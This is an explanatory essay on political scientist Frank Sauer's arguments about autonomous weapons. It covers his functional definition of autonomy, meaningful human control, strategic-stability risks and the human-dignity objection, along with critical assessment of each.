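# Frank Sauer on autonomous weapons and human control

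## Who Frank Sauer is and what he means by weapon autonomy and human control

Frank Sauer is a German political scientist who works on nuclear weapons and new military technology, especially autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already have a few such systems. Sauer argues that states should bind themselves by law to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, which means that people must substantively control an attack rather than just press a button on a machine's advice. He thinks the strategic and ethical risks of giving up that control outweigh the military gains. Much of his argument depends on the words "autonomy" and "control", which he uses somewhat differently from their everyday senses.

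### Career and affiliations

Sauer studied political science, sociology, philosophy and international law at Goethe University Frankfurt, where he also took his doctorate. His book *Atomic Anxiety* (2015) is about deterrence, taboo and the non-use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Metis Institute's *List of Publications*, he wrote about nuclear terrorism in 2007 and armed drones in 2012, and has published steadily on autonomous weapons since about 2014, sometimes with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Elvira Rosert. His research with Rosert on regulating these weapons won the Bernard Brodie Prize in 2022, according to his Metis Institute staff profile, *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*.

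Sauer leads research at the Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight, which is based in Munich at a university of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. The institute researches international politics and advises the Policy Department of the Federal Ministry of Defence. This is an unusual position for someone with ties to a campaign against "killer robots", since the ministry would field such weapons.

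The institute's own series, the Metis Studies, began in February 2018 with the Metis Institute's *The security-policy effects of digitisation* (2018). The studies are short papers for practitioners. They leave out references, and the earlier ones carry a notice that the views are the authors' and not those of the ministry, the armed forces or the university. The first study already deals with autonomy in weapon systems. Of the later ones, three are the most useful for Sauer's views on it:

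- No. 20, the Metis Institute's *Conventional arms control and emerging technologies* (2020)
- No. 28, the Metis Institute's *Uncrewed systems* (2022)
- No. 40, the Metis Institute's *Artificial intelligence in the armed forces* (2024), which Sauer wrote with Julian Werner

Sauer makes his fullest scholarly case in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), a journal article that he signed as a research fellow of the university. An earlier report, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2018) by Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues, came out of a task force that he led for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party. His 2017 article with Altmann on strategic stability predates the Metis series. The 2021 article is a better guide to his reasoning than the Metis Studies, which are more useful for understanding what he wants the Bundeswehr to do.

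Sauer has ties to two organisations with similar initials, ICRAC and the ICRC. ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is a network of scholars formed in 2009. Sauer has been a member since 2010, according to the online course chapter *Autonomy in weapons systems*, and ICRAC's directory page *Frank Sauer* lists his current post. The ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, is a humanitarian body long associated with the laws of war. It has published Sauer's work and he uses its definition of autonomous weapons, but he is not a member. He is also linked to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty, through ICRAC, which co-founded the campaign.

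Sauer's Metis post and ICRAC membership are current, but two advisory roles are harder to date and may have ended. The first is with the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an independent group of experts that started in March 2017 to inform the diplomats in Geneva, with funding from the German Foreign Office. iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods* (2017) said the panel would finish by the end of 2018, yet Sauer still gave it as a current affiliation in 2021. The second is on a commission that examines the responsible use of technology in the Future Combat Air System, a Franco-German project for a new generation of combat aircraft. The ICRC's *Frank Sauer*, an author page on the Red Cross blog that carried a post of his in September 2021, lists him as senior adviser to the panel and subject matter expert on the commission. His staff profile still names both,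 without dates, among the memberships through which he built his network.

### Autonomy as a function

The diplomacy happens mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered to cause needless suffering to combatants or to hit civilians indiscriminately. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group's latest three-year round ended in September 2026 with a final report that Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described as significantly watered down.

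Participants in these talks call the subject "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, a label Sauer uses reluctantly. He argues that lethality is irrelevant, because states have also prohibited weapons that do not kill, such as blinding lasers, and that "autonomy" makes machines sound like agents that reason and can bear responsibility. He uses the word simply to mean that a machine, not a human, performs some function of a weapon while the weapon is in operation.

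Sauer divides an attack into the steps of the targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain, to see which functions are at stake. The steps are to find a target, fix its position, track it, select it for attack, engage it with force and assess the effect. A machine can take over any of these steps. A drone that flies between waypoints by satellite navigation already does part of the finding without a pilot. Image recognition can sort what the sensors pick up and rank it for attack, a use that Study No. 40 of the Metis Institute foresees for the German infantry. Sauer calls a weapon autonomous when the machine completes the whole cycle, including selection and engagement, which the ICRC calls the critical functions and which most of the debate is about. The drone and the image recognition don't meet this definition on their own, because a person may still decide what to hit and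 when.

The change can be as small as a software update. Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles an area and waits for a target. According to the same study, an update automated its target selection and engagement, which also made it immune to jamming on its final approach.

Sauer's wording has varied slightly. Study No. 20 of the Metis Institute counts a weapon as fully autonomous if it runs through the cycle without human intervention "or even human supervision". The 2021 article requires only that nobody intervenes. The 2021 wording clearly covers an air defence battery whose crew watches the screen and can shut the system down, while the earlier wording arguably does not.

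Sauer's definition focuses on the last two decisions, and in 2021 he deliberately set aside how automation affects the earlier ones. By this definition, a system that generates hundreds of targets for a human to approve is not an autonomous weapon, even if the human approves every one. Sauer treats the danger such a system poses as a matter of human control.

### Weapons that already qualify

The test is what the machine does, so it applies to weapons that have been around for years. Sauer's best example is Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts for radar signals. According to Amoroso and colleagues, it detects a signal, checks a database to find out whether the radar is friendly, and dives on the source if it is not. No human picks the individual radar, and the weapon cannot tell whether the radar stands in an anti-aircraft position or on the roof of a school.

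His other examples are Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, and Patriot, a ground-based air defence missile system. Both can fire without human input at missiles in the last stretch of their flight. In a working paper for Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy, BAKS (2018), Sauer remarked that such air defences had been "fully autonomous" by his definition all along and that hardly anyone had noticed. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, by Bode and Watts, also traces automated and autonomous technologies in loitering munitions back to the 1980s.

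So the issue already exists, and it does not depend on artificial intelligence. Phalanx, for example, needs no machine learning. According to Sauer, recent AI has made autonomous targeting, once limited to a few military niches, usable in nearly any weapon.

### Why he rejects a list of criteria

Many delegations in Geneva wanted to define LAWS first and regulate them afterwards, as states had done with landmines. Sauer thinks this was a mistake from the start and says some governments asked for a definition to stall.

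His main reason is that autonomy does not define a class of weapons. Almost any system can acquire autonomous functions, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether it has them. The difference may be a click in the user interface. Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that Amoroso and colleagues discuss, is an example. In laser-guided mode, a human selects each target. In lock-on mode, the operator loads targeting data and marks out an area, and the missile searches that area for armoured vehicles and attacks them by itself. The missile is an autonomous weapon in only one of these modes, so a list of prohibited hardware would have to both include and exclude it.

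Counting weapons does not work for autonomy either. Nuclear treaties and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe worked because the parties could agree on what a missile or a tank was and count them. Study No. 20 concedes that twenty uncrewed vehicles are easy to count, but counting them does not show whether they can fight as an autonomous swarm, which is worth far more than twenty separate machines. In a networked force, it may also be unclear where one weapon ends and the next begins, since the sensor, the software and the launcher can be in different places.

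A criterion based on intelligence has a different defect, because it excludes every existing weapon. Britain once reserved "autonomous" for machines that understand a situation as a competent human would. Perhaps no weapon will ever meet that standard, so the definition postpones the problem indefinitely, even though Harpy is already in service.

Some states also tried to keep systems like Phalanx out of the talks by calling them "automatic". They argued that an automatic system stays in one place and repeats a few programmed actions in a controlled setting, whereas an autonomous one has more time and more room to manoeuvre. Sauer answers that engineers don't draw this distinction. The car industry's standard for driverless vehicles defines levels of "driving automation" and describes the highest as full autonomy. He would rather distinguish weapons by what they shoot at. A gun that destroys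 incoming mortar shells saves soldiers' lives and raises no humanitarian concern, but the debate began over guns that select people as targets.

This is persuasive up to a point, but the discarded distinction returns in the 2018 report. There, Amoroso and colleagues want to exempt defences against munitions, which they call SARMO systems (for "sense and react to military objects"). By their criteria, such a system is fully programmed in advance, works from a fixed base in an uncluttered environment, cannot set itself a new goal, stays under constant human watch and cannot be used against people. Several of these features are what the states meant by "automatic". Sauer can fairly reply that the list describes conditions of use and does not define a kind of machine, but the list still shows that regulators who take the functional view will end up writing criteria somewhere.

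### What counts as control

If no class of weapons is to be banned, the rule has to govern what people do. Sauer wants to turn "meaningful human control", a phrase from the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, into a positive duty. States would have to decide which steps of the targeting cycle a machine may perform and which a human must perform.

Study No. 40 of the Metis Institute gives the most compact account of what the duty demands. Operators must understand how the system works, be able to predict its effects, and be able to step in at any time if necessary. They can then take legal and ethical responsibility for what happens. The study warns against confusing this with compulsory remote control, so a machine may act by itself as long as the three conditions hold.

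Conversely, a human who approves every attack may still have no control. The study illustrates this with two figures from Greek myth. In a centaur, the human head directs the animal's strength, as when a loitering munition finds a target and a person who knows the situation examines it and decides whether to attack. In a minotaur, the animal's head sits on a human body. The study's example is a battle management system that feeds targets to an operator so fast that the operator approves attacks every minute, or every second, without understanding what is going on. Psychologists call the underlying habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it "automation bias."

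Sauer's standard is therefore not "human in the loop", the common phrase for requiring a person to act before each attack can proceed. That requirement can be too strict, as with missile defence, or too weak, as with the minotaur. When the German Defence Ministry moved away from the phrase in its AI guidelines, a shift noted in Security.Table's *BMVg AI Guidelines*, Sauer and his co-author Vanessa Vohs responded to the new rules in July 2026 with an article titled, in translation, "Bye bye, human in the loop". His view of the phrase explains the title, which might otherwise seem odd coming from an ICRAC member.

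### The frigate and the tank

Sauer divides control into two parts. Control by design is what engineers build into the hardware, software and interface. Control in use is what commanders and crews exercise in a particular situation, through their tactics and procedures. Control by design calls for a minimum standard that every system has to meet, while control in use varies with the situation. He therefore holds that no single standard of meaningful human control fits all weapons, and he illustrates this with two cases.

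The first example is a navy frigate whose combat system can select targets and fire by itself. It is built to shoot only at incoming anti-ship missiles, and the crew switches on the autonomous mode for brief periods at sea, where there is little else to hit. Sauer counts this as human control even though the machine performs both critical functions. The example mostly meets the three conditions of Study No. 40. The crew can predict what the system will do because so few things could trigger it, and the captain who turned it on can answer for the result. The crew's power to intervene is weaker. Amoroso and colleagues admit that people hardly ever have time to veto a single shot by this type of defence, and that being able to shut the system down is not the same thing. People exercise their judgment earlier, when they decide what the system may fire at and when to turn it on.

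If a battle tank with an AI-assisted gun is sent into a city, Sauer demands that a human trigger every shell and know enough about the scene to make an informed decision. Nobody can predict ten minutes ahead who will be standing in a doorway. A person who decided only when switching on the gun would be approving shots in situations they had never imagined, so a human has to decide at the moment of each shot.

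The two cases differ in target, surroundings and duration all at once, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. A case like Brimstone in lock-on mode would. Suppose it searches a bounded stretch of empty desert for tanks. There are no civilians it could mistake for targets, but there are crews inside the tanks. The 2018 report would forbid this, since it exempts only defence against munitions. In 2021 Sauer wrote more cautiously that arguably all targets other than munitions might require more human involvement. The later course chapter *Autonomy in weapons systems*, which restates much of his article, accepts autonomous force against military objects within limits of time and space. The position seems to have loosened over the years, which shows in intermediate cases like this one.

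### Five levels of supervision

In the 2018 report, Amoroso and colleagues adapted an older ten-step scale for supervising machines into five levels for weapons. Human involvement is greatest at level 1 and disappears at level 5.

| Level | Who does what | Verdict of Amoroso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about the target before every attack | The ideal, to aim for whenever possible |
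| 2 | Software lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human has the time and attention to judge them |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it | The minimum, with a known risk of automation bias |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a human has a short time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without a human | Unacceptable, except in defence against munitions |

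The step from level 3 to level 4 is the important one, because at level 4 the attack goes ahead if the human hesitates, while at level 3 nothing happens. According to the report, this undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians in cases of doubt. The report also links level 4 to the 2003 Iraq war, when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft, including a British Tornado.

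The exception at level 5 is narrow. The German system MANTIS, which shoots down shells and mortar rounds, reportedly runs at level 3 most of the time but can operate alone. It could probably also compute where a round came from, and an army could have another weapon automatically fire back at that spot. The report rules this out because the mortar might stand in a residential street, fired by remote control, with no attacker nearby. A commander would first have to judge whether there is a legitimate target there.

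The scale's weakness is that the lowest permitted level of human control, level 3, is one at which the human check is known to fail. The report itself cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on the control of Tomahawk cruise missiles. When the computer was wrong, operators who approved a single recommendation did significantly worse than operators who chose from a list. Decades of experience with Patriot point the same way. There seems to be some unease about level 3 in the report too, since its executive summary accepts levels 1 to 3, but its closing recommendation is that a human deliberate before every individual attack, which is level 1.

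### Is the standard too vague?

One objection to a rule that requires different things on a frigate and in a tank is that any government could declare its own practice "meaningful" and carry on. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, urged Germany to define "human control" before it campaigned for an international ban. Sauer's own task force had similarly criticised the United States for requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, and Britain for promising human control without specifying what type.

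Sauer proposes a graded scheme in which the required level of human control varies with the situation, by rules known in advance. States would agree on the factors that determine that level: the weapon, the environment, the type of target and the duration of the mission. They would set minimum standards for design, for example for the ergonomics of the interface, and then assign levels of supervision in use. To reach agreement, he proposes that governments compare real systems and scenarios in the GGE until they share an understanding of the details.

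He also has a precedent, although he uses it to defend a different concept, human dignity. The law of war already has rules that depend on hard-to-define terms, and nobody concludes that those rules are worthless. It defines a civilian only negatively, as someone who is not a combatant. Proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, has no numerical threshold, and commanders have to assess it case by case.

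The precedent shows that a standard can be open-ended and still be law, but it is less reassuring about enforcement. Outsiders arguing about proportionality can at least see the dead and the ruined building, whereas a strike looks much the same whether a person thought about it for a minute or a machine decided in a millisecond. Sauer himself says that outside inspection will not reveal the difference, and Study No. 28 of the Metis Institute calls for new verification tools that do not yet exist. Minimum design standards are the more promising half of the scheme, because a procurement office can test an interface before it buys the weapon. For now, only a crew's own armed forces can check how the crew uses that interface under fire.

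## The argument from speed, escalation and strategic stability

Sauer accepts that weapon autonomy has military value. Most of the gains he lists in his 2021 article come from removing the radio link between a weapon and its operator. An enemy can jam or hijack that link, and the transmissions can reveal the weapon's location. Without the link, one person can run dozens or hundreds of machines, which saves on personnel. The machines can also fight as a swarm, a group of small craft that coordinate among themselves and attack from many directions at once.

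Sauer thinks armed forces want autonomy mainly because it saves time. A signal needs a moment to reach a remote operator, who then has to think and reply, so a weapon that doesn't need the reply can fire first.

But speed only helps against a slower opponent. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions except where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber warfare. He added that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate decisions to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. Each side therefore has a reason to automate further because the other might.

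Altmann and Sauer judge this race by two tests from the Cold War. An arms race is unstable if each side's new weapons push the other to deploy more. A crisis is unstable if the weapons give an advantage to whoever attacks quickly, before checking the facts. Missiles with several independently aimed warheads failed both tests. They made a first strike more tempting and put pressure on the other side to launch its own missiles on warning, within the 10 to 30 minutes before the enemy's arrived.

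### Software that anyone can copy

Autonomy needs sensors and software, which are harder for other states to block than the ores, centrifuges and large state effort that a nuclear weapons programme needs. Altmann and Sauer point out that the price of lidar, the laser sensor that driverless cars use to see the road, had dropped from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and hackers can steal it. Since universities and technology companies do most of the research, Sauer doubts that any country can keep a monopoly like the one the United States once had on stealth aircraft.

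Sauer uses armed drones to estimate how fast autonomy will spread. Altmann and Sauer counted 2 countries with armed drones in 2001 and 10 in 2016, and Sauer's 2021 article gives 38. The last increase may be partly due to broader counting. The think tank New America supplied both the list of 10 and the later total, and its list had grown to 28 by 2017 because it included countries that only had development programmes or demonstrators. The trend is still clear, and moving to autonomy can require little new hardware, as when a software update automated Russia's Lancet.

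Altmann and Sauer concede that autonomous weapons will vary in quality. A professional army wants a hard-to-build weapon that works reliably and complies with the law of war, while a militia may be content with a drone that fires at anything matching a simple pattern. Sauer also notes that Stinger anti-aircraft missiles are too expensive to use against swarms of cheap, disposable drones, which is one reason the United States is developing lasers and microwave weapons.

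This explains why a technical lead would not last, but not yet why anyone would be less safe, since many weapons have spread without causing accidental wars.

### Five million lines of code

Sauer next argues that autonomous weapons fail in new ways, some of which an enemy can provoke. In 2011 Iran seems to have captured an American drone by feeding it false satellite navigation data. A few strips of reflective tape on a stop sign can fool a driverless car's image recognition. Sauer expects carmakers to solve this problem eventually, because they have plenty of training data and work in a regulated environment where other road users cooperate. An army has less data and an opponent who is trying to deceive it.

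Weapons also contain ordinary programming mistakes. Sauer cites a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which is about the best that the software industry achieves. For an illustrative system with five million lines, the sum is:

- 5,000 × 0.1 = 500 errors at the low end
- 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500 errors at the high end

Sauer says that military systems with "several million" lines of code, such as the F-35 fighter's software, come with thousands of errors. At five million lines, this is true only towards the upper end of his range. The calculation also does not measure how many of the errors matter, since it counts a misaligned label on a screen the same as a fault in target selection. The F-35 has a pilot, so software in crewed aircraft has these errors too.

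The argument therefore has to address who catches mistakes. A pilot may notice an error and stop, whereas an unsupervised weapon may carry on, and the same error could affect a whole fleet running the same software. Updates can introduce new errors, and engineers cannot isolate and remove an individual fault in a neural network as they can in conventional code. A human supervisor helps only if they are paying attention, which automation bias makes less likely.

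### When machines fight machines

Altmann and Sauer worry more about interactions between two sides' weapons than about failures involving only one side's. They imagine a political crisis in which rival swarms operate close together. Each side's software has to detect an attack within a split second and then dodge or shoot back, because a swarm that waits may not survive. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, or a sudden turn by the other side, could set off an exchange of fire that no government wanted. Neither side can test how the swarms would interact beforehand, because enemies will not share their software.

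Their evidence comes from commerce. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. This can happen if one program always prices a book just below its rival's copy, while the other always charges a quarter more than the first. Either rule is harmless alone, but together they raise the price by almost a quarter in every round. The "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010 did more damage. Share prices collapsed, partly because of high-speed trading programs, until automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading.

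Altmann and Sauer see one crucial difference between markets and war. A stock exchange has an authority that can halt trading for everybody, and no such authority stands above two hostile states. Some other differences make the analogy less frightening. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second with anyone in the market, while a swarm has limited ammunition and fuel and can only hit targets within range. A clash between swarms could be over in minutes without turning into a war, unless governments or other automated forces responded. On the other hand, regulators learn from frequent small crashes, and traders can recover lost money. An army would have little experience to learn from, and people might be dead. The analogy shows that simple programs can produce results nobody intended, but it can't show how likely a war is.

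Jean-Marc Rickli describes a closer parallel in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute collection that also includes Sauer's chapter on nuclear risk. In a 2016 hacking contest, autonomous systems attacked and defended computers. One system stopped halfway through. Another repaired some damage but crippled the machine it was supposed to protect in the process. This was a real contest between opposing machines, although the failures Rickli reports were self-inflicted and did not escalate.

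Sauer also cites a wargame that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reported in 2020. Players could set their simulated forces to act autonomously, and some put theirs on "full auto" to signal resolve. In one case the automated systems then responded to an unanticipated situation with force, which the players had not intended to use.

One incident in one exercise shows that such an accident is conceivable under that game's rules. To estimate its likelihood, researchers would need many games, including some in which people kept the decision to fire. The players also knew that nobody would die. Still, the game includes a motive that the stock market comparison lacks. The players handed over control because it made their threats more believable.

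### The Petrov case

If machines can trigger escalation by accident, a person needs time to stop it. Sauer's main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty on 26 September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported, with the highest level of confidence, the launch of first one American nuclear missile and eventually five. Petrov decided that the alarm was false because the system was new and he did not fully trust it, because five missiles made little sense as the opening of a nuclear war, and because he had a gut feeling.

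Accounts of what Petrov did next differ. Sauer's 2019 chapter says he did not report the alert to his superiors, Sauer's 2021 article says he gave them the all-clear, and another chapter in Boulanin's collection says he reported a malfunction. The 2021 article also wrongly places the alarm during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that it says the Soviets mistook for cover for a nuclear attack. The exercise took place in November 1983, several weeks after the alarm.

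The error does not undermine Sauer's main point, that Petrov drew on knowledge from outside the warning system. Altmann and Sauer mention other false alarms of the period, including one caused by a training tape accidentally fed into the warning computers. Each time, people double-checked and held back. But a different officer might have passed Petrov's warning on, and these cases all come from a world in which nuclear war did not happen, so we can't infer from them how reliable human judgment is.

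Petrov also had minutes to think. Sauer compares his case with a simulation that General David Goldfein of the US Air Force presented in 2019. In it, a satellite spotted an enemy ship and machines passed the data to an American destroyer, where a human decided only whether to fire. Sauer warns that removing this person would lose the "Petrov effect". But much of that effect is already lost if the person has three seconds and a screen full of machine recommendations. The Petrov case therefore supports slower procedures at least as much as it supports keeping a human at the end of a fast one.

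### Following submarines

Sauer finally extends the argument from conventional weapons to nuclear ones. He thinks governments are unlikely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch in the foreseeable future, but he is concerned about "entanglement", the growing ability of non-nuclear weapons to threaten nuclear forces and the radars and communications they depend on.

His example is Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship developed with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to follow submarines for long periods. Submarines with nuclear missiles matter to stability because they are hard to find. A country that loses its bombers and land-based missiles in a surprise attack can still retaliate from the sea, so its enemy gains little by attacking first. If uncrewed ships could follow every submarine, the country would be less sure it could retaliate, and in a crisis its government might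 feel it had to use its missiles before it lost them.

Sauer acknowledges that experts dispute whether the oceans will ever become "transparent" in this way, and that Sea Hunter will not upset the nuclear order on its own. Even reliable tracking could leave an attacker with an unacceptable risk of retaliation. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea, and its rival has a 90 per cent chance of following each one, independently of the others. The chance of following all four is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 per cent. That leaves about a one in three chance that at least one submarine would be free to retaliate.

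Sauer replies that governments will distrust each other if they merely believe that their nuclear forces have become vulnerable. This is plausible, since military planners tend to assume the worst, but it is difficult to test, and almost any new sensor could cause the same fear.

A bigger problem for Sauer's overall case is that a ship that only follows submarines is not an autonomous weapon by his own definition, because following belongs to the early steps of an attack. Altmann and Sauer say in a note that it makes no difference to deterrence whether an autonomous underwater vehicle is armed or just tracks submarines for other weapons to attack. If so, a law requiring human control over the decision to fire would leave the threat to submarines in place. Reducing that threat would take a separate agreement about where such vessels may go or what they may follow.

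### Is autonomy the cause?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose chapter precedes Sauer's in the 2019 collection, agrees that conventional uses of AI may pose the greatest risk of nuclear escalation. But he attributes this risk to the speed of warfare and says that autonomy does not necessarily make a system destabilising. Hypersonic missiles, which leave little time for warning, could have the same effect. A country that fears losing within hours, whether to a swarm or to missiles, may let commanders use nuclear weapons without further orders or may launch on warning.

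On Horowitz's account, human control helps if it slows the fighting down, but it does little to reduce the risk from fast weapons that humans control well.

Horowitz also thinks automation could help. Good software might recognise an attack sooner, giving leaders more time to think, and could take over repetitive work in which tired or distracted people make mistakes. Horowitz expects the danger to vary by country. A state confident that it could retaliate after any attack has little reason to put its forces on a hair trigger, but a weaker nuclear power might have reason to.

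Autonomy might also deter attacks in some cases. The RAND players thought that switching to automatic made their resolve more credible, and a potential attacker might indeed hesitate if threats or persuasion could not stop the defence from firing. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. In principle, a government with that assurance has less need to launch quickly. But such systems would also make an error much harder to stop, so the benefit depends on their reliability, which nobody can test under real conditions.

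Uncrewed weapons can also make restraint easier, because losing one kills nobody. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Altmann and Sauer stress the opposite effect, that leaders who risk no soldiers may be readier to attack in the first place, and they cite wargames in support. Both effects may be real, so that small clashes become more common but leaders feel less pressure to avenge each one.

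Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that their escalation mechanism would not operate against an opponent without autonomous weapons, and that armed forces have their own reason to keep humans involved, since a fast-moving error could destroy friendly units. Their argument is most convincing for two nuclear-armed rivals with similar autonomous forces close together in a crisis, and much weaker as an objection to autonomous weapons in general.

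### What has changed since 2020

Some of the technical premises are out of date. In 2017 Altmann and Sauer wrote that autonomous weapons were "not yet operational". They then distinguished "automatic" from "autonomous" systems. Sauer later dropped that distinction, and by his later definition Harpy already counted as an autonomous weapon. Air combat technology has also advanced since Sauer's 2020 blog post about a machine that beat a human 5–0 in a simulated dogfight. By November 2026 the Swedish company Saab had flown its own AI agents on a real fighter, the Gripen E, according to the German defence news site hartpunkt's *Saab stellt eigenen KI-Agenten für zukünftige Kampfflugzeugsysteme vor* (2026).

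In his 2019 chapter, Sauer also described AI as limited to "extremely narrow tasks" and ruled out anything like Petrov's judgment for the foreseeable future. The first claim is out of date, because general-purpose models now work through unfamiliar problems in many fields. The second is harder to settle, since false nuclear alarms are rare and an enemy might deliberately deceive the machine. Escalation would be a worry even with very capable systems, because two of them can still misinterpret each other's actions, especially if each has to act before it can get more information.

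The war in Ukraine has brought automated target recognition into regular use, but it is a poor test of Altmann and Sauer's argument. They were mainly concerned with swarms pushing two countries from a crisis into war, and Russia and Ukraine were already fighting. The Metis Institute's Study No. 40 (2024) says that NATO forces would never have accepted the automated targeting of Russia's Lancet drone for service, and probably not similar Ukrainian software either.

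That study also shows how Sauer's emphasis has shifted. In 2017, he and Altmann ended by praising "some remainder of human slowness". In 2024, he and Werner present faster detection and decisions as the main advantage of military AI and urge the Bundeswehr to experiment with it, as long as people keep meaningful control. They still warn that an enemy may fool expensive targeting systems with very simple means, but they do not discuss accidental war between machines or threats to nuclear forces.

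Sauer still writes about speed and deterrence. The Metis Institute's publication list for 2026 includes an academic article on the lethality of weapons and a newspaper piece titled, in translation, "War has gotten faster and deadlier". His study of deterrence for the institute's series, Metis (2025), discusses the "stability-instability paradox", in which smaller conventional wars between two nuclear powers may become more likely if both are sure that neither will go to extremes over limited interests. Autonomous weapons would complicate this paradox because they make small clashes easier to undertake, while entanglement could undermine the confidence that a clash will stay small.

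According to the same study, early writers on nuclear strategy gave fear of retaliation as much weight as sober calculation. Advocates of autonomy consider a machine's lack of fear an advantage because the machine will not panic. But if fear has helped keep nuclear powers from attacking each other, that lack of fear is also a drawback.

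## The argument from human dignity

Sauer argues that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates that person's dignity. This objection would remain even if autonomous weapons became reliable and rival governments agreed to keep them apart. Those changes would remove most of the danger he describes in his argument about escalation, which depends on how the weapons behave.

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought this objection to the Human Rights Council in 2013. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, later based it on a right to dignity. Sauer took it up with Elvira Rosert. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), urge campaigners to put it first, and Sauer repeats the case in his 2021 article. In outline, it runs:

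1. Every human being has a dignity that forbids others to treat them as a mere object or a means to an end.
2. Killing in war can respect that dignity only if a human being recognises that another human is about to die and takes the decision onto their own conscience.
3. An autonomous weapon has no conception of what it means to take a life. To the weapon, the victim is a data point.
4. So anyone who lets an algorithm decide to kill a person treats that person as an object.
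5. Soldiers have dignity just as civilians do, so the wrong is the same whoever dies and however accurately the weapon picks its targets.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Rosert and Sauer defend only briefly. Following the scholar Peter Asaro, they hold that a death is "meaningless and arbitrary" if no human deliberately decided on it. They also argue that modern wars already place little political or financial burden on democratic societies, and they fear that a society will lose touch with basic humanitarian norms if no soldier has to live with having killed. This prediction could come true even if the victims suffered no special wrong, but it needs evidence about how delegating killing affects a society, which they don't offer.

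### Why they don't argue from mistakes

Opponents of autonomous weapons have usually argued that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, and Rosert and Sauer agree. Programmers have no definition of a civilian to write into software, and recognising one requires understanding social situations. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, gives the examples of insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry rifles.

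Rosert and Sauer think, though, that this argument has two faults as the main case for a ban. Better technology could defeat it, and campaigners already get drawn into hypothetical disputes about what future machines will be able to do. It also implies that killing soldiers by algorithm is acceptable as long as no civilian is hurt. A government could then accept the argument and still use the weapons on the high seas or in a marked-out "kill box" where it expects no civilians. Rosert and Sauer are wary of the Martens Clause for a similar reason. This provision of the law of war appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, and lawyers disagree about what it requires.

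In 2019 they called the necessary technical progress unlikely but not impossible. It looks more likely now, so their worry seems more justified. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, also wants a ban, but unlike them she finds the limits of machines the most convincing reason for it. She sees no good reason to expect that anyone can program or train a machine to understand what is morally acceptable.

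The dignity argument depends more on technology than Rosert and Sauer suggest, because step 3 is also a claim about what machines can't do. If a future system understood what a death means, step 3 would be false. If Rosert and Sauer then relied on their principle that only humans may decide to kill humans, whatever machines understand, they would need a different justification for it, because the machine's mindlessness would no longer explain why the killing is wrong.

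### The hijacked airliner

Sauer draws legal support from the German constitution, the Basic Law, whose first article makes human dignity inviolable. A law of January 2005 allowed the German armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it as a weapon against human lives. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck down this power. Sauer takes from it the principle that the state may not use the passengers as mere instruments, even to save people on the ground.

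The ruling supports step 1 but gives little support to the rest of the argument. The judges found a violation only insofar as the shot would affect innocent people on board. In a commentary on the case, the jurist Oliver Lepsius likewise says the ruling bars deliberately causing the death of innocent people. The law of war allows an army to kill enemy soldiers, so the judgment doesn't show that killing them with a machine wrongs them.

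The judges were also objecting to a decision that people, not a machine, would have made. Even if those people had agonised over shooting down the airliner, the passengers' dignity would still have suffered. A conscientious human decision is therefore not enough to respect dignity. Sauer's argument requires that it be necessary, and the ruling doesn't settle that.

According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the federal government also lacked the power to pass such a rule. The court was considering an emergency at home, which differs from a war. In war, the rule of proportionality allows some attacks that will probably kill civilians. If the court's reasoning applied there unchanged, it would rule out many ordinary air strikes by human pilots.

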